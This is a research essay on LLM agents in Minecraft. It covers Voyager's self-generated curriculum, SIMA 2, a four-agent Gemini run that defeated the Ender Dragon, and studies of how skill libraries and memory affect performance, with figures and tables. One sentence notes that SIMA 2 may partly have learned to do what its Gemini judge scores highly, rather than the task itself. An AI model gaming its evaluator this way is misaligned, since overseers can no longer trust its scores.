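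In a second experiment, GPT-4 invented tasks for a simulated kitchen and wrote code to check them. The agent learned 13 tasks. It learned only 2 when tasks were generated randomly and selected by learning progress, and none when they were both generated and selected randomly. GPT-4's advantage came partly from proposing easier tasks. Each agent was scored only on tasks its own system had selected, and many of the random tasks were long and strange.

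*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a follow-up, makes more use of the record of past tasks. A model writes a new task after reading a few related ones from an archive, which is too long to fit in one prompt. A second request then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. The separate check helps because models are often better at judging a task than at inventing one. Voyager has no such check, so it relies on GPT-4 to read the list of completed tasks and avoid repeating them.

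*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, separates the roles even further. SIMA 2 is an agent that plays three-dimensional games from screen images, using a keyboard and mouse. One Gemini model sets it practice tasks that seem achievable from its current position. Another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts, so its weights change, unlike those of GPT-4 in Voyager.

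The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in the agent's earlier training. They began with a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At first the agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. The same Gemini judge scored both training and evaluation, so the agent may partly have learned to do what the judge scores highly.

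In the full version, the team prompted the task-setter to focus on skills that help a player progress, including crafting, using menus and building. The task-setter also received the agent's scores and assigned more practice where they were low. For example, the agent struggled at first with ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu but eventually learned to use it. When people then guided the agent through the game's tech tree, it got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

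The SIMA team write that they can easily adjust the mix of tasks by changing the task-setter's prompt. They don't measure how much the mix changes, so this is weaker evidence than VoyagerVision's shift toward building. But the design shows how an agent's past scores can change what it practices even when the task-setter's instruction to help it progress stays the same. Poor crafting scores, for example, lead to more crafting tasks.

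It also makes "the agent's own goals" harder to identify, because in ASKA one model chooses the practice tasks and another carries them out. The combined system arguably sets its own goals, but after the practice, the model that had learned to play went back to taking instructions from people.

### Control over tasks and ownership of goals

Designers have more control over the general range of tasks than over particular ones. They can turn an explorer into a builder by rewriting a page of prompt text, or have a person set the tasks instead. Particular tasks also depend on the terrain, the agent's record of past tasks and the model's tendencies. For example, GPT-4 proposed crafting copper swords, which the designers didn't want.

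A better experiment could put numbers on this. Researchers could save one moment in a run, with its inventory and task lists, and ask for the next task hundreds of times under different aims and with different models. They could then compare the proposals directly, without waiting to see which items the agent managed to get. A simple measure of the effect of changing the aim from I₁ to I₂ is

D = ½ Σ |P(g | I₁, s, h, M) − P(g | I₂, s, h, M)|

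where the sum runs over all the tasks that the model proposes. D is 0 if the two aims produce the same mix of tasks and 1 if they have no tasks in common. Suppose the exploring prompt produces iron mining 70 percent of the time and fishing 30 percent, while the building prompt produces iron mining 20 percent of the time and a wooden pole 80 percent. Then D is half of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8, or 0.8. Replacing M instead of I would give a comparable figure for the model.

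But the figures wouldn't show how much of a task comes from the designer and how much from the model, because each input's effect depends on the others. For example, the model matters a lot under Szeider's nearly empty prompt and probably much less under Voyager's rules.

Knowing everything that influences the next task would still not settle whose choice it is. What someone has for dinner at home may depend on their doctor's advice, the food in the house, what they ate yesterday and their tastes. New advice might change every dinner for a month, but the dinners would still be that person's choice because they could ignore the doctor. A hospital patient's meals can depend on the same four things, but the kitchen chooses them. None of these experiments let the agent set its instruction aside, so they couldn't show whether it would have kept to the aim if it had a choice.

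## What agents do when given one goal and no curriculum

Voyager's persistence is poor evidence that it has goals of its own, because its aim has no end point and its harness keeps prompting it for new tasks. An agent with a goal it can finish is a better test, because we can see what it does afterwards. In Google DeepMind's run with Gemini 4 Argon, published by Faldor and colleagues in October 2026, four agents had a single goal. They reached it, and the session continued for about another day.

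### The setup

Each of the four agents controlled one player in a randomly generated survival world on Easy difficulty. They received some general instructions and a one-paragraph objective to defeat the Ender Dragon. They could talk through the game's chat and keep shared notes. Faldor and colleagues gave them "no instructions about the game, no curriculum, no skill library", no route, and no tools beyond the standard Mineflayer library and its pathfinding plugin.

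The Gemini agents made their own plans and wrote and debugged all their own programs, without Voyager's fixed sequence of requests for a task, code and a verdict.

A fifth agent, the Observer, watched for cheating and did not play. The researchers followed the run on a live dashboard and could have paused or stopped it, but never intervened.

The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then it had written 2,783 programs, 22 percent of which ended in an error. The players had died 605 times, mostly to monsters, or about once every 11 minutes for each player.

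### How one goal became many subtasks

The dragon lives in a separate dimension called the End, and the game fixes most of the route there. A player usually has to:

1. Make iron tools and build a portal to the Nether, an underworld full of lava.
2. Kill creatures called blazes there and collect the rods they drop.
3. Collect ender pearls, usually by killing tall black creatures called endermen.
4. Combine the pearls with powder from the rods to make eyes of ender.
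5. Use the eyes to find a stronghold, an underground fortress.
6. Put eyes into the frame of the portal there and step through to the End.

Earlier language-model agents in Minecraft mostly reported results from the tech tree, such as making diamond tools, which is a much shorter route.

An agent with a fixed goal like this can find many of its subtasks by working backwards. It needs the portal to fight the dragon, eyes of ender to open the portal, and ender pearls and blaze rods to make the eyes. It continues until it reaches something it can do now, such as chopping a tree. Voyager's agent can't work backwards from "discover as many diverse things as possible" because that goal has no last step, so it needs the curriculum to choose among many possible discoveries.

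This may explain why the Gemini team managed without a curriculum, while ReAct and Reflexion, which had an open-ended aim, never made a wooden tool. But Gemini 4 Argon is also more than three years newer than the GPT-4 that ran those agents. It might manage an open-ended aim without a curriculum, and nobody has tested this.

The route leaves a lot undecided, especially for a team. About ten minutes into the run, the agents were proposing roles for themselves in the chat, though nobody had told them to divide the work. They also went to recover items that teammates had dropped when they died, which no recipe requires but which helps a group whose members die often.

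To find the stronghold, they used triangulation. An eye of ender flies a short way towards the nearest stronghold when a player throws it, so one throw gives a direction but no distance. A second throw from somewhere else gives another line, and the stronghold is near the point where the two lines cross:

p₁ + a·d₁ = p₂ + b·d₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are where the player threw the eyes, and d₁ and d₂ are the directions the eyes flew. Solving for the distances a and b gives the crossing point. For example, suppose a player at (0, 0) sees the eye fly 3 blocks east for every 4 blocks south, and another eye thrown from (600, 0) flies due south. The lines cross at (600, 800), so the player can walk straight there and start digging.

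Voyager would have had trouble even proposing the task of working out a location, because its verification request would contain nothing to show that the agent had done it.

The dragon fight took nearly 14 hours, about half the run. Crystals on top of tall pillars in the End heal the dragon, so a team that attacks only the dragon can lose its progress. The agents discovered this during the fight. Gemini 4 Argon's training data presumably covered the crystals, since guides to the game explain them, but the agents still had to connect that information to what was going wrong. They stacked dirt until they could reach the crystals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*.

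Those who think agents set their own goals can cite "destroy the crystals" as a good example, since no human wrote it and it came out of a problem the agents had met. Supporters of the standing-instruction view would answer that it is even more clearly a means than Voyager's iron mining. Destroying a crystal matters only because it stops the dragon from healing. Anyone who knows the game can check whether it helps to kill the dragon, while whether mining iron serves Voyager's aim depends partly on what GPT-4 considers interesting.

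### The code that the agents kept

The team started without a skill library but built something like one, accumulating 42 helper functions that later programs could call. A single fix for a crafting problem appeared in 655 programs, nearly a quarter as many as the team wrote before the win.

The agents built up a skill library at least partly because their general instructions asked them to make reusable tools and keep shared notes. They decided for themselves which code to keep, what it should do and when to use it.

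Voyager's harness stores every verified program, while the Gemini team saved about one helper for every 66 programs it wrote. The popularity of the crafting fix suggests that the agents saved some code because they kept running into the same problem.

### Two other dragon kills, and the limits of this one

Faldor and colleagues cite two community projects that had recently reported killing the dragon. In the first, by a developer or group called AI Bengineering, a single agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 killed it on September 15, 2026. The agent played on Normal difficulty, where monsters hit harder than on Easy, but had 37 ready-made commands for playing Minecraft. In the second, a developer named Malde paired a planning model with one that selected actions. That system played on Peaceful difficulty, which removes most of the danger from monsters, in a fixed world known to suit speedruns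 (attempts to finish the game as fast as possible).

So the Gemini team's kill was not the first by a language-model agent. Faldor and colleagues claim only the first complete win with just the standard Mineflayer library, and without a world scouted in advance or other game-specific tools written by people. The missing tools matter more to the question of goals than the order of the wins, because a set of 37 commands written for Minecraft already reflects some human judgment about which actions are useful. The Gemini agents had less such guidance, so more of the structure in their play must have come from the model and the game.

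Much of this came from the model, because Gemini 4 Argon's training had already covered both Minecraft and Mineflayer. The team didn't have to discover that strongholds exist or what an eye of ender does. An agent in an unfamiliar game could receive an equally clear goal and be unable to work backwards from it.

Mineflayer also helped the agents, and during the fight it gave them the dragon's internal state, which human players never see. On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard, and hunger can't kill a player.

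The result also comes from a single run, during which the server restarted six times. It was the researchers' first launch, so they didn't pick it out of many failures, but one success is weak evidence of how often the same setup would win. Other strong agents have failed to kill the dragon. The best of those described in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 16 of 24 milestones on the way to it.

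### Dying on purpose

During the fight, the agents sometimes jumped into the void, the empty space around the islands of the End, to reset the dragon. A player who falls into the void dies and comes back to life elsewhere.

For most of a Minecraft game, staying alive is useful for almost any goal. A dead player loses time and normally drops everything it is carrying, which is why the teammates had items to recover. But survival was only a means to the agents' objective, not part of it, and they chose to die when dying looked more useful than living.

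Supporters of the standing-instruction view can use this as evidence, since the agents seem to have put the assigned goal above everything else. If the agents had cared about their players' lives for their own sake, we might expect them to show some reluctance, or at least to look for another way to reset the dragon.

But each player had already died dozens of times and come back, so another death meant losing only a few minutes and perhaps some equipment. Human players accept the same losses, and no one concludes that they have no goals of their own. A better test would use Minecraft's hardcore mode, where a player who dies can't return to play. Even there, an agent that stayed alive might only be protecting its chance to kill the dragon.

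The jumps show that the agents could reverse an ordinary rule of play when it conflicted with the objective. Voyager can't reverse the rules in its prompt, such as the ban on shelters. An agent given a short objective and few rules has more freedom than one given a page of rules, even though its objective is much narrower than "discover diverse things".

### After the dragon was dead

The session continued for about a day after the dragon's death. The agents wrote 2,839 programs in the whole session, but only 56 in that last day. That is roughly 2 an hour, compared with 102 an hour before. If those 56 programs each ran for about as long as the session's median program, the four players were active for a combined half hour or so.

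This looks like strong support for the standing-instruction view. Four agents planned, fought and built for more than 27 hours, then almost stopped acting in the game once they had done what they were told. They still had a whole world available, a working team and dozens of useful functions. Many human players keep playing at that point.

Yet the drop could have other explanations. Faldor and colleagues don't report what the agents did during that day or whether anyone told them to stop. The harness may have stopped prompting them, in which case their inactivity isn't evidence of what they would have chosen. A program count also leaves out anything that happens outside the game. Tom's Hardware reports that the run cost about $520 in tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The whole session, including the Observer and the day after the win, cost $810, with no breakdown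 between the two. Some of the extra money could have gone on chat, notes or plans that never became programs. The drop therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the team's activity depended on the assigned goal.

Agents that did nothing after winning may still have had goals of their own. They had been given an objective, and nobody told them that they were free to do as they liked once they had met it. A builder who finishes a wall and waits for the next job may have plenty of private goals but not think the building site is the place to pursue them. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the claim that the agents had their own goals harder to test. If activity after the win would have counted as evidence for that claim, inactivity should count at least a little against it.

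An assigned goal doesn't guarantee steady work either. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* described a 141-hour Minecraft test of an OpenAI model. The model got further than any other AI system, but after an exploding monster called a creeper killed it, it farmed potatoes for hours. Potatoes are food, so some farming could serve almost any goal in survival mode, but several hours of it looks more like drift. This suggests that the assigned goal doesn't explain everything an agent does. It is weak evidence that the model had a goal of its own, since an agent can also get stuck in a routine that serves no goal.

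### Aims that end and aims that don't

The Gemini team and Voyager differ in whether their goal has a stopping condition. Once the Gemini agents kill the dragon, they have no reason under that objective to do anything more. Voyager always has a reason to continue, because one more discovery would serve its aim a little better however much it has already found.

Part of what looks like self-direction in Voyager comes from its open-ended aim, because the same model with a finite aim might finish and stop. Voyager's public code allows a similar comparison, since it can run without the automatic curriculum. In that mode, the model and skills can be the same, but the code doesn't prompt GPT-4 for another task once the agent has finished the user's.

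An endless aim usually comes with a harness that never stops asking, and the two are easy to confuse:

| Agents | Aim | Can they finish it? | What prompts them to continue | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Discover diverse things | No | The harness asks for another task | Pursued new tasks until the run ended |
| Gemini team | Defeat the Ender Dragon | Yes | Not reported for the day after the win | Wrote 102 programs an hour before the win and about 2 afterwards |
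| Szeider's agents | No task, but "continuous exploration" | No | Each reply starts a new cycle | Projects or self-study for all ten cycles |
| Island agents | No task | Nothing to finish | An automatic message asks them to go on | Games, building and experiments for 30 hours |

The agents in the last two rows had no assigned task and stayed busy, which suggests that a model without one doesn't simply sit idle. But in every row where activity clearly continued, something outside the model also kept prompting it to act.

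Szeider's runs show how easily an outside aim can come to look like the agent's own. The o3 agent that designed an ant-colony algorithm began by setting itself the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". The last two words come from its prompt. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the human operator about its purpose, learned that it was there to explore without guidance, and added this to its description of itself.

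The o3 agent's work on that aim is harder to trace to the prompt. Within the open-ended aim, it gave itself a finite project, which was to add a repellent signal to the algorithm. It worked out the mathematics, wrote a program and found four bugs by going through the code step by step. In the tenth cycle, it was planning fixes when the run reached its limit.

Supporters of the view that agents set their own goals would say that people live this way too. Nobody completes the aim of having an interesting life, but people pursue it through projects that do end, such as writing a book or learning a piece of music. On the standing-instruction view, the endless aim explains why there is always another project, and the model decides what it will be. The two views differ mainly over what drives the agent to keep starting projects. The evidence from these runs favours the standing-instruction view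 on this point, because the known sources of persistence are the wording of the aim and the harness that repeats the request.

Two changes would make the evidence much stronger. Researchers could give Voyager a finite aim, such as getting a diamond, and allow GPT-4 to answer that there is nothing more to do. They could also tell the Gemini team at the start that it can spend its time as it chooses after the dragon is dead, and then send it only neutral messages. If Voyager kept proposing tasks after getting the diamond, or the team began to build a town, the aim and the harness could no longer fully explain the behavior. The 56 programs that the team wrote after its win might already include the start of such a project, or they might only have the four players stand around the exit portal and check their inventories.

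## How much stored skills improve performance

A simple view is that a skill library makes an agent better at its tasks without changing which tasks it gets. For example, a stored program for smelting iron would help with any task that needs iron. Voyager's design gives this view some support, because the prompt used to choose a task contains no skills.

Researchers can measure the competence directly. They set a task g, run the agent with its library L and then without it, and compare the chances of success:

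gain(g) = P(success | g, L) − P(success | g, no library)

Many evaluations of skill libraries count steps or prompting iterations instead of task completions, since a library can also speed up tasks that the agent would have completed without it. Both measures compare performance on the same tasks, so they leave out any effect of the library on which tasks the agent chooses.

An agent may also store information other than skills, such as where it once saw diamonds. This may help it find diamonds again without making it more skilled, so a good test has to separate the effect of such information from the effect of stored skills.

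### Voyager with and without its library

When Wang and colleagues removed the skill library, Voyager kept finding new items for a while and then levelled off. It took 29 iterations on average to make iron tools, compared with 21 with the library, and it never made a diamond tool, which the full system did in one run. The library did not speed up stone tools, which took 11 iterations with it and 9 without.

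Stored skills probably help less with early tasks because the library starts empty. By the time the agent makes a stone pickaxe, it has stored only a few programs, and the task is short enough for GPT-4 to write the code from scratch. Later tasks have more steps, and GPT-4 can make a mistake in each step it has to write. As an invented example, suppose a program needs eight steps and GPT-4 gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It will get all eight right in about 43 percent of attempts (0.9⁸). If stored programs handle six of the steps, GPT-4 has to get only two right, and the figure rises to 81 percent. This assumes that the stored programs always work, but real ones sometimes fail.

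Wang and colleagues also tested whether the skills were useful in a new world. They emptied the agent's inventory, gave it one of four new tasks and allowed up to 50 iterations. GPT-4 broke each task into smaller goals, so the automatic curriculum was not used. AutoGPT, one of the simpler agents from the main experiment, was tested on the same tasks. The table gives the average number of iterations and the number of successes in three attempts.

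| Task | Voyager with library | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | Never |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) |

The library cut the average by 40 percent for the golden sword, 31 percent for the compass and 22 percent for the lava bucket. The reduction may have been smallest for the lava bucket because the agent has to find lava, and a program for crafting buckets doesn't help with that.

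AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in 4 with Voyager's library, so the skills were useful even to an agent that hadn't written them. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without a library. Most of its advantage over AutoGPT must have come from something else, probably the cycle of checking and repairing code, since AutoGPT has no self-verification.

Three runs per condition is very few. Wang and colleagues give a ± figure with most averages, and if these are standard deviations, a t-test shows roughly which differences are larger than chance would usually produce:

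t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 3)

Here x̄ is an average and s its standard deviation. With three runs in each condition, t must exceed about 2.8 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The compass took 26 ± 3 iterations without the library and 18 ± 2 with it, which gives a t of 3.8. For the golden sword t is 1.8, and for the lava bucket it is only about 1. Of these three results, only the compass is convincing by itself, although the agent did better with the library on all four tasks.

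It is also unclear how the skills helped. GPT-4 can call the stored programs in its prompt, but it can also use them as examples of working Mineflayer code. Wang and colleagues didn't test a library of irrelevant programs, such as ones for fishing and shearing sheep, which would have provided the examples without the useful functions.

### Saved procedures and remembered places

Su and colleagues built a memory system, MFM, that keeps skills and facts in separate files, which makes their effects easier to tell apart. It stores images and records of past actions, notes about places, the current plan, and short procedures that the agent chooses to write for itself. The agent sees the game as images and acts through basic controls such as turning, walking and attacking, so even a simple task takes many steps.

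In one run, an agent using GPT-6 Astra dug a descending staircase by hand, which took about 180 game steps. It then wrote a program that cuts one stair in a given direction, and called it 60 times. Another program mines two blocks from the wall in front of the agent and picks up whatever drops. The agent broke its first diamond ore on the 27th call to this program.

Su and colleagues measured the benefit of stored skills by giving agents three new tasks, with and without programs that an agent had written during an earlier task.

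| Task | Steps without programs | Steps with programs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron shield | 2,422 | 1,705 | 30% |
| Climb out | 2,010 | 1,867 | 7% |
| Cook meat | 640 | 476 | 26% |

Each figure is an average of five runs. Every agent finished its task with or without the programs, so the programs only made agents faster at tasks they could already finish. Without a measure of how much the runs varied, it is hard to tell whether the 7 percent difference is more than chance.

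Agents with no procedures of their own also made less progress on longer tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell from 9.7 to 8.7 of the 10 milestones on the way to a diamond, and from 10.7 to 9.0 of the 24 on the way to killing the Ender Dragon. Agents that kept their procedures but lost their stored images did slightly worse, averaging 8.0 and 8.3. The difference between losing procedures and losing images could be chance, since each condition had three runs, but images that let an agent look back at places it has been seem to matter at least as much as procedures.

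Remembered facts had a much larger effect in another experiment. Su and colleagues gave new agents none, part or all of the memory of an agent that had already explored the same world. Each new agent had to find and mine iron, diamond or gold. Agents with no inherited memory succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts, compared with 11 of 12 for agents with the full memory.

Most of the agents that succeeded knew where the ore was and dug straight to it. Agents whose inherited memory ended before the earlier agent found the ore did no better than agents with no memory. The improvement therefore came from knowing the ore's coordinates, which are useless in a new world. Voyager's transfer test used a new world, so remembered coordinates could not help.

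Su and colleagues also tested MFM on KiCad, a program for designing electronic circuits. With GPT-6 Astra, the average score was 0.267 without lasting memory and 0.413 with a memory that the researchers cleared after each task. Letting the agent keep its memory between tasks raised the score only to 0.440. Lessons from earlier tasks therefore helped much less than keeping track of the current one.

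### An audit with control groups

*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test of whether experience makes a Minecraft agent more capable. An agent first practises for a fixed number of game steps and stores what it has learned. The test then freezes the agent's memory and resets the world and inventory, so that items left over from practice, such as a pickaxe, aren't mistaken for skill. The agent then attempts a new task, and the harness checks each stage against the state of the game.

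The agent attempts the new task under four conditions:

- with no stored experience
- after related practice, such as making a stone pickaxe before a test on making a stone shovel
- after unrelated practice, such as collecting cactus and pumpkins
- after the related practice in reverse order

The unrelated condition tests whether any practice would have helped as much, and the reversed condition tests whether the order matters. All three kinds of practice last the same amount of time.

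The transfer test uses three short sequences of the benchmark's 80 tasks. The next table shows Song and colleagues' scores converted to the average number of stages agents completed, over five runs per condition.

| Practice and test | Stages in the test | No experience | Related | Unrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch planks, then acacia planks | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Wooden axe, then wooden shovel | 5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
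| Stone pickaxe, then stone shovel | 8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Related experience didn't raise the average in any of the three tests, and in both tool tests the agents did worse with it than with no experience. In the stone-tool test, every agent without experience completed the first stage, collecting a log, but three of the five with related experience did not.

The evidence of harm is still weak. The average loss in the stone-tool test is 0.8 of a stage, but with only five runs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.8 stages to a gain of 0.2. Song and colleagues conclude only that they found no stable benefit.

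Their agent also differed greatly from Voyager. It was a version of JARVIS-1, in which a language model plans and a neural network called STEVE-1 turns short written instructions into mouse and keyboard actions. Its memory held written records of earlier attempts, each with the plan, the outcome and a sentence of advice, but no code. Most of these attempts had failed. In the related practice for the stone-tool test, 21 of 62 recorded attempts at a stage succeeded. Voyager, by contrast, stores only programs that have passed verification.

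The practice was also short, at 3,600 steps, or about three minutes of play, for stone tools. The agent couldn't reliably collect wood, so advice about making a shovel was of little use. In a separate test of 12 longer sequences, STEVE-1 completed 8.4 percent of the stages when it received the task instructions directly. JARVIS-1 with GPT-5.6 Sol as its planner completed 1.5 percent, the same as an agent that did nothing.

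For these reasons, the results are little evidence of how much a library of working programs helps. But the design is better than the one Wang and colleagues used, and it would suit Voyager well. If a library of unrelated skills also cut the number of iterations needed to make a compass from 26 to about 18, little of the improvement would come from reusing the right code.

### Lessons in words

*MineEvolve* (2026), which shares researchers with *MC-EvoBench*, reports much better results from written experience, even though its agent also relies on STEVE-1. The agent stores skills from successes and remedies from repeated failures. A skill lists when to use it, the steps, and how to check the result. A remedy pairs a problem with a repair. For example, if crafting fails because the recipe needs a larger grid, the remedy is to place a crafting table and try again.

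A filter keeps out entries that are vague, such as "try again", or that the agent couldn't carry out. When the agent gets stuck, it keeps the part of its plan that has worked and uses the remedies to rewrite the rest.

MineEvolve measured how performance changed as the skill store grew by freezing the store at several sizes and testing the agent on difficult tasks it hadn't practised. These tasks all involved iron, redstone, diamonds or armour.

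| Practice episodes | Skills | Remedies | Success on difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.1% |
| 50 | 31 | 44 | 29.7% |
| 100 | 56 | 78 | 31.5% |
| 200 | 94 | 128 | 33.5% |
| 400 | 143 | 191 | 35.0% |

The first 50 episodes added 4.5 percentage points to the success rate, while the last 200 added only 1.5. Returns diminished as the library grew, probably because the agent meets the most common problems early. The average number of language model calls per task rose only from 7.8 to 8.3, so the improvement didn't come from calling the model much more often.

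Remedies alone worked better than skills alone in all four groups of difficult tasks, and the two together worked best. If this holds for other agents, Voyager loses useful information when it discards the code and feedback from failed tasks, and its next attempt may repeat the same mistakes.

More detailed records also helped. When the agent recorded only whether each step had succeeded, its success rate on the difficult tasks was 27.1 percent. Free-form reflections on what had happened raised it to 30.0 percent, and the full records, which included the type of failure and any change in the inventory, raised it to 37.1 percent. This may partly explain why the JARVIS-1 agent, with its single sentence of advice, did so much worse, though MineEvolve's agent also had far more practice. MineEvolve didn't test a store of unrelated lessons, so its results wouldn't fully satisfy Song and colleagues'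 standard.

The team also compared ways of preparing agents for diamond tasks. Agents with an empty store succeeded 2.9 percent of the time. Practising only diamond tasks raised this to 13.9 percent, practising only easier tasks raised it to 16.4 percent, and practising a mixture raised it to 17.6 percent. Practising only diamond tasks presumably helped less because an agent that keeps failing to make its first iron pickaxe learns little about diamonds. This is a good argument for combining a library with a curriculum.

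*EvolvingBrain* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also learns from failures. The system looks for the cause of a failed attempt, writes a "trap skill" about how to avoid or escape the problem, and has the agent retry the task from the beginning. If the agent fails again, the system revises the skill or writes another. It then draws general procedures from the successful attempts. A successful attempt can also produce a trap skill if the agent wasted time.

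A system from Liu and colleagues that gives agents stored procedures and warnings raised the average success rate on a set of Minecraft tasks by 11.6 percentage points across three language models. They report that both the procedures and the warnings contributed. But the system also gives the agent a running summary of the current task, which may account for some of the gain.

### Earned skills and supplied ones

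An agent can also use skills that people wrote for it. Odyssey, another Minecraft agent, uses a library written by its developers, with 40 primitive skills and 183 compositional ones, which combine simpler skills. If the aim is only to make an agent competent, it may not matter whether the agent wrote the code.

The experiments above don't settle whether learned or human-written skill libraries are better, because none of them compared the two in the same agent. AutoGPT's four successes show that an agent can benefit from skills it didn't learn itself. Voyager also depends on human-written code, since nearly every skill in its library calls basic commands that its designers wrote. Removing the library left those commands in place, so the ablation measured how much learned skills add to human-written ones.

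Earned skills have the advantage of fitting the agent's own weaknesses. EvolvingBrain builds a separate store for each language model because a warning that helps one may be unnecessary for another. An agent can also earn skills where no human has thought to write any.

The main disadvantage is that whatever decides which skills are good enough to keep can be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other physical equipment, describes a comparison of 13 automatic systems for judging whether a robot had completed a task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures.

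The effect on a library depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge is right with probability a for both successes and failures, and a share s of the agent's programs really work. The share of stored programs that work is then

a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)(1 − s))

If the judge is right 77 percent of the time (a = 0.77) and half of all programs work, 77 percent of the stored programs work. If only a fifth of all programs work, that figure drops to 46 percent. A library therefore fills up with bad programs fastest on hard tasks, where the agent needs the most help. Voyager's judge may well be more accurate than this, because it reads an exact inventory instead of interpreting images of a robot. Human-written skills can contain errors too, but a person can test them in several situations before the agent uses them.

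### What a stronger model adds

A better language model also improves performance, and its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the store. Su and colleagues tested three models on the dragon task with and without their memory system. These are the average numbers of milestones, out of 24:

| Model | No lasting memory | MFM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.0 | 10.7 | 4.7 |
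| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.3 | 16.0 | 9.7 |

Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra added only 0.3 milestones without memory, but 5.3 with it. The 16 milestones therefore can't be divided into a fixed share from the model and a fixed share from the memory. The stronger model was better at using the memory, or at deciding what to put in it.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the weakest model gaining the most. These are the success rates of their agents in Minecraft:

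| Model | No stored skills | EvolvingBrain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.7% | 73.0% | 15.4 points |
| Kimi K3 | 69.8% | 79.4% | 9.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 78.8% | 10.1 points |

With stored skills, Qwen did better than the two stronger models did without them, so stored skills can make up for using a weaker model on some tasks. The two studies' results may differ because their tasks differ. Where a strong model already succeeds most of the time, written skills mainly give a weaker model knowledge that the strong one already has. To reach the dragon, every model has to keep track of a long and specific history, which general knowledge can't replace.

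A skill library also can't always compensate for a weak model, because the agent can store only programs that its model manages to write. Voyager found far fewer items when GPT-3.5 wrote its code, even though it still had its library.

In MineEvolve, experience and the choice of planning model had effects of similar size. Across five planning models, the success rate on difficult tasks ranged from 32.1 to 40.2 percent, a difference of 8.2 points. Four hundred episodes of experience raised the rate by 9.9 points for one of the models between those extremes.

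Moving an agent to a new world is the best way to tell these gains apart. The recorded location of a diamond becomes useless there, which would eliminate most of the improvement from 1 to 11 successes in Su and colleagues' ore experiment. Stored programs still run, but their savings are more modest, such as the 22 to 40 percent fewer iterations that Voyager needed for three of its new tasks. The model keeps its general knowledge and can write missing programs again, as the Gemini 4 Argon agents did when they started without a library. With a model that strong, a stored program for crafting a pickaxe probably saves some time and prevents a few errors, while the coordinates of a stronghold could save hours of searching if the agent stays in the same world.

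## How stored skills affect later behaviour

The opposing view is that a skill library also influences which tasks the agent tries next, because that choice depends partly on what it can already do. Skills learned for one purpose may gradually lead the agent to tasks that were never planned.

In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey that draws on 124 papers, Li (2026) treats the library as part of the agent's state and argues that changes to it alter "the distribution of future actions". But an agent's actions can change while its tasks stay the same. For example, a new shovel program could change how an agent makes shovels without affecting which tasks it gets.

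### Three routes in Voyager

The first way stored skills affect later behaviour is by changing the agent's inventory and task lists, which appear in the request for a new task. The request doesn't include the skills themselves. Wang and colleagues describe the two task lists as a guide to the agent's "capabilities frontier". For example, if a stored smelting program helps the agent make an iron pickaxe, the next request shows the pickaxe, and GPT-4 can sensibly propose mining diamonds. Without the program, the request might show a stone pickaxe and a failed task labelled as too hard, and GPT-4 might propose fishing instead.

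The second way stored skills affect later behaviour is through imitation. The five stored programs that GPT-4 sees when it writes code also serve as examples, and models tend to copy examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this tendency experience-following. When the researchers added errors to the starting memory of AgentDriver, a driving agent, its performance dropped quickly within 500 runs, even though its memory stayed fixed. Voyager relies on the same tendency when it applies old skills to new tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that fighting zombies is similar to fighting spiders, so a program for one can help with the other. But if the zombie program uses a sword, GPT-4 may never try a bow on the spiders.

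Third, stored skills affect later behaviour when other skills call them. The programs that many others depend on will often be among the oldest, and GPT-4 wrote those when it had the fewest examples to work from.

Because Voyager has a standing instruction to seek novelty, its list of completed tasks steers it towards tasks it hasn't done. Its skill library, however, encourages it to reuse the methods it used on earlier tasks. One would therefore expect Voyager's tasks to keep changing while its methods become more settled.

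### An illustration: a desert and a forest

Imagine two Voyager agents with the same model, the same standing instruction and empty libraries. One starts at the edge of a desert and the other in an oak forest. The details here are invented:

| | Desert start | Forest start |
|---|---|---|
| First tasks | Mine sand, mine cactus | Mine oak logs, craft a table |
| First wood | Acacia, from nearby savanna | Oak |
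| First use of a furnace | Smelt sand into glass | Cook pork |
| Shovel program | Looks for acacia | Looks for oak |

The desert agent and the forest agent both eventually make iron tools, because the tech tree offers few other routes. If both were moved to the same birch forest with empty inventories but kept their records and libraries, GPT-4 might propose hunting pigs to the desert agent and making glass to the forest agent, since only the other agent has done each task. Their lists of completed tasks would gradually become more alike.

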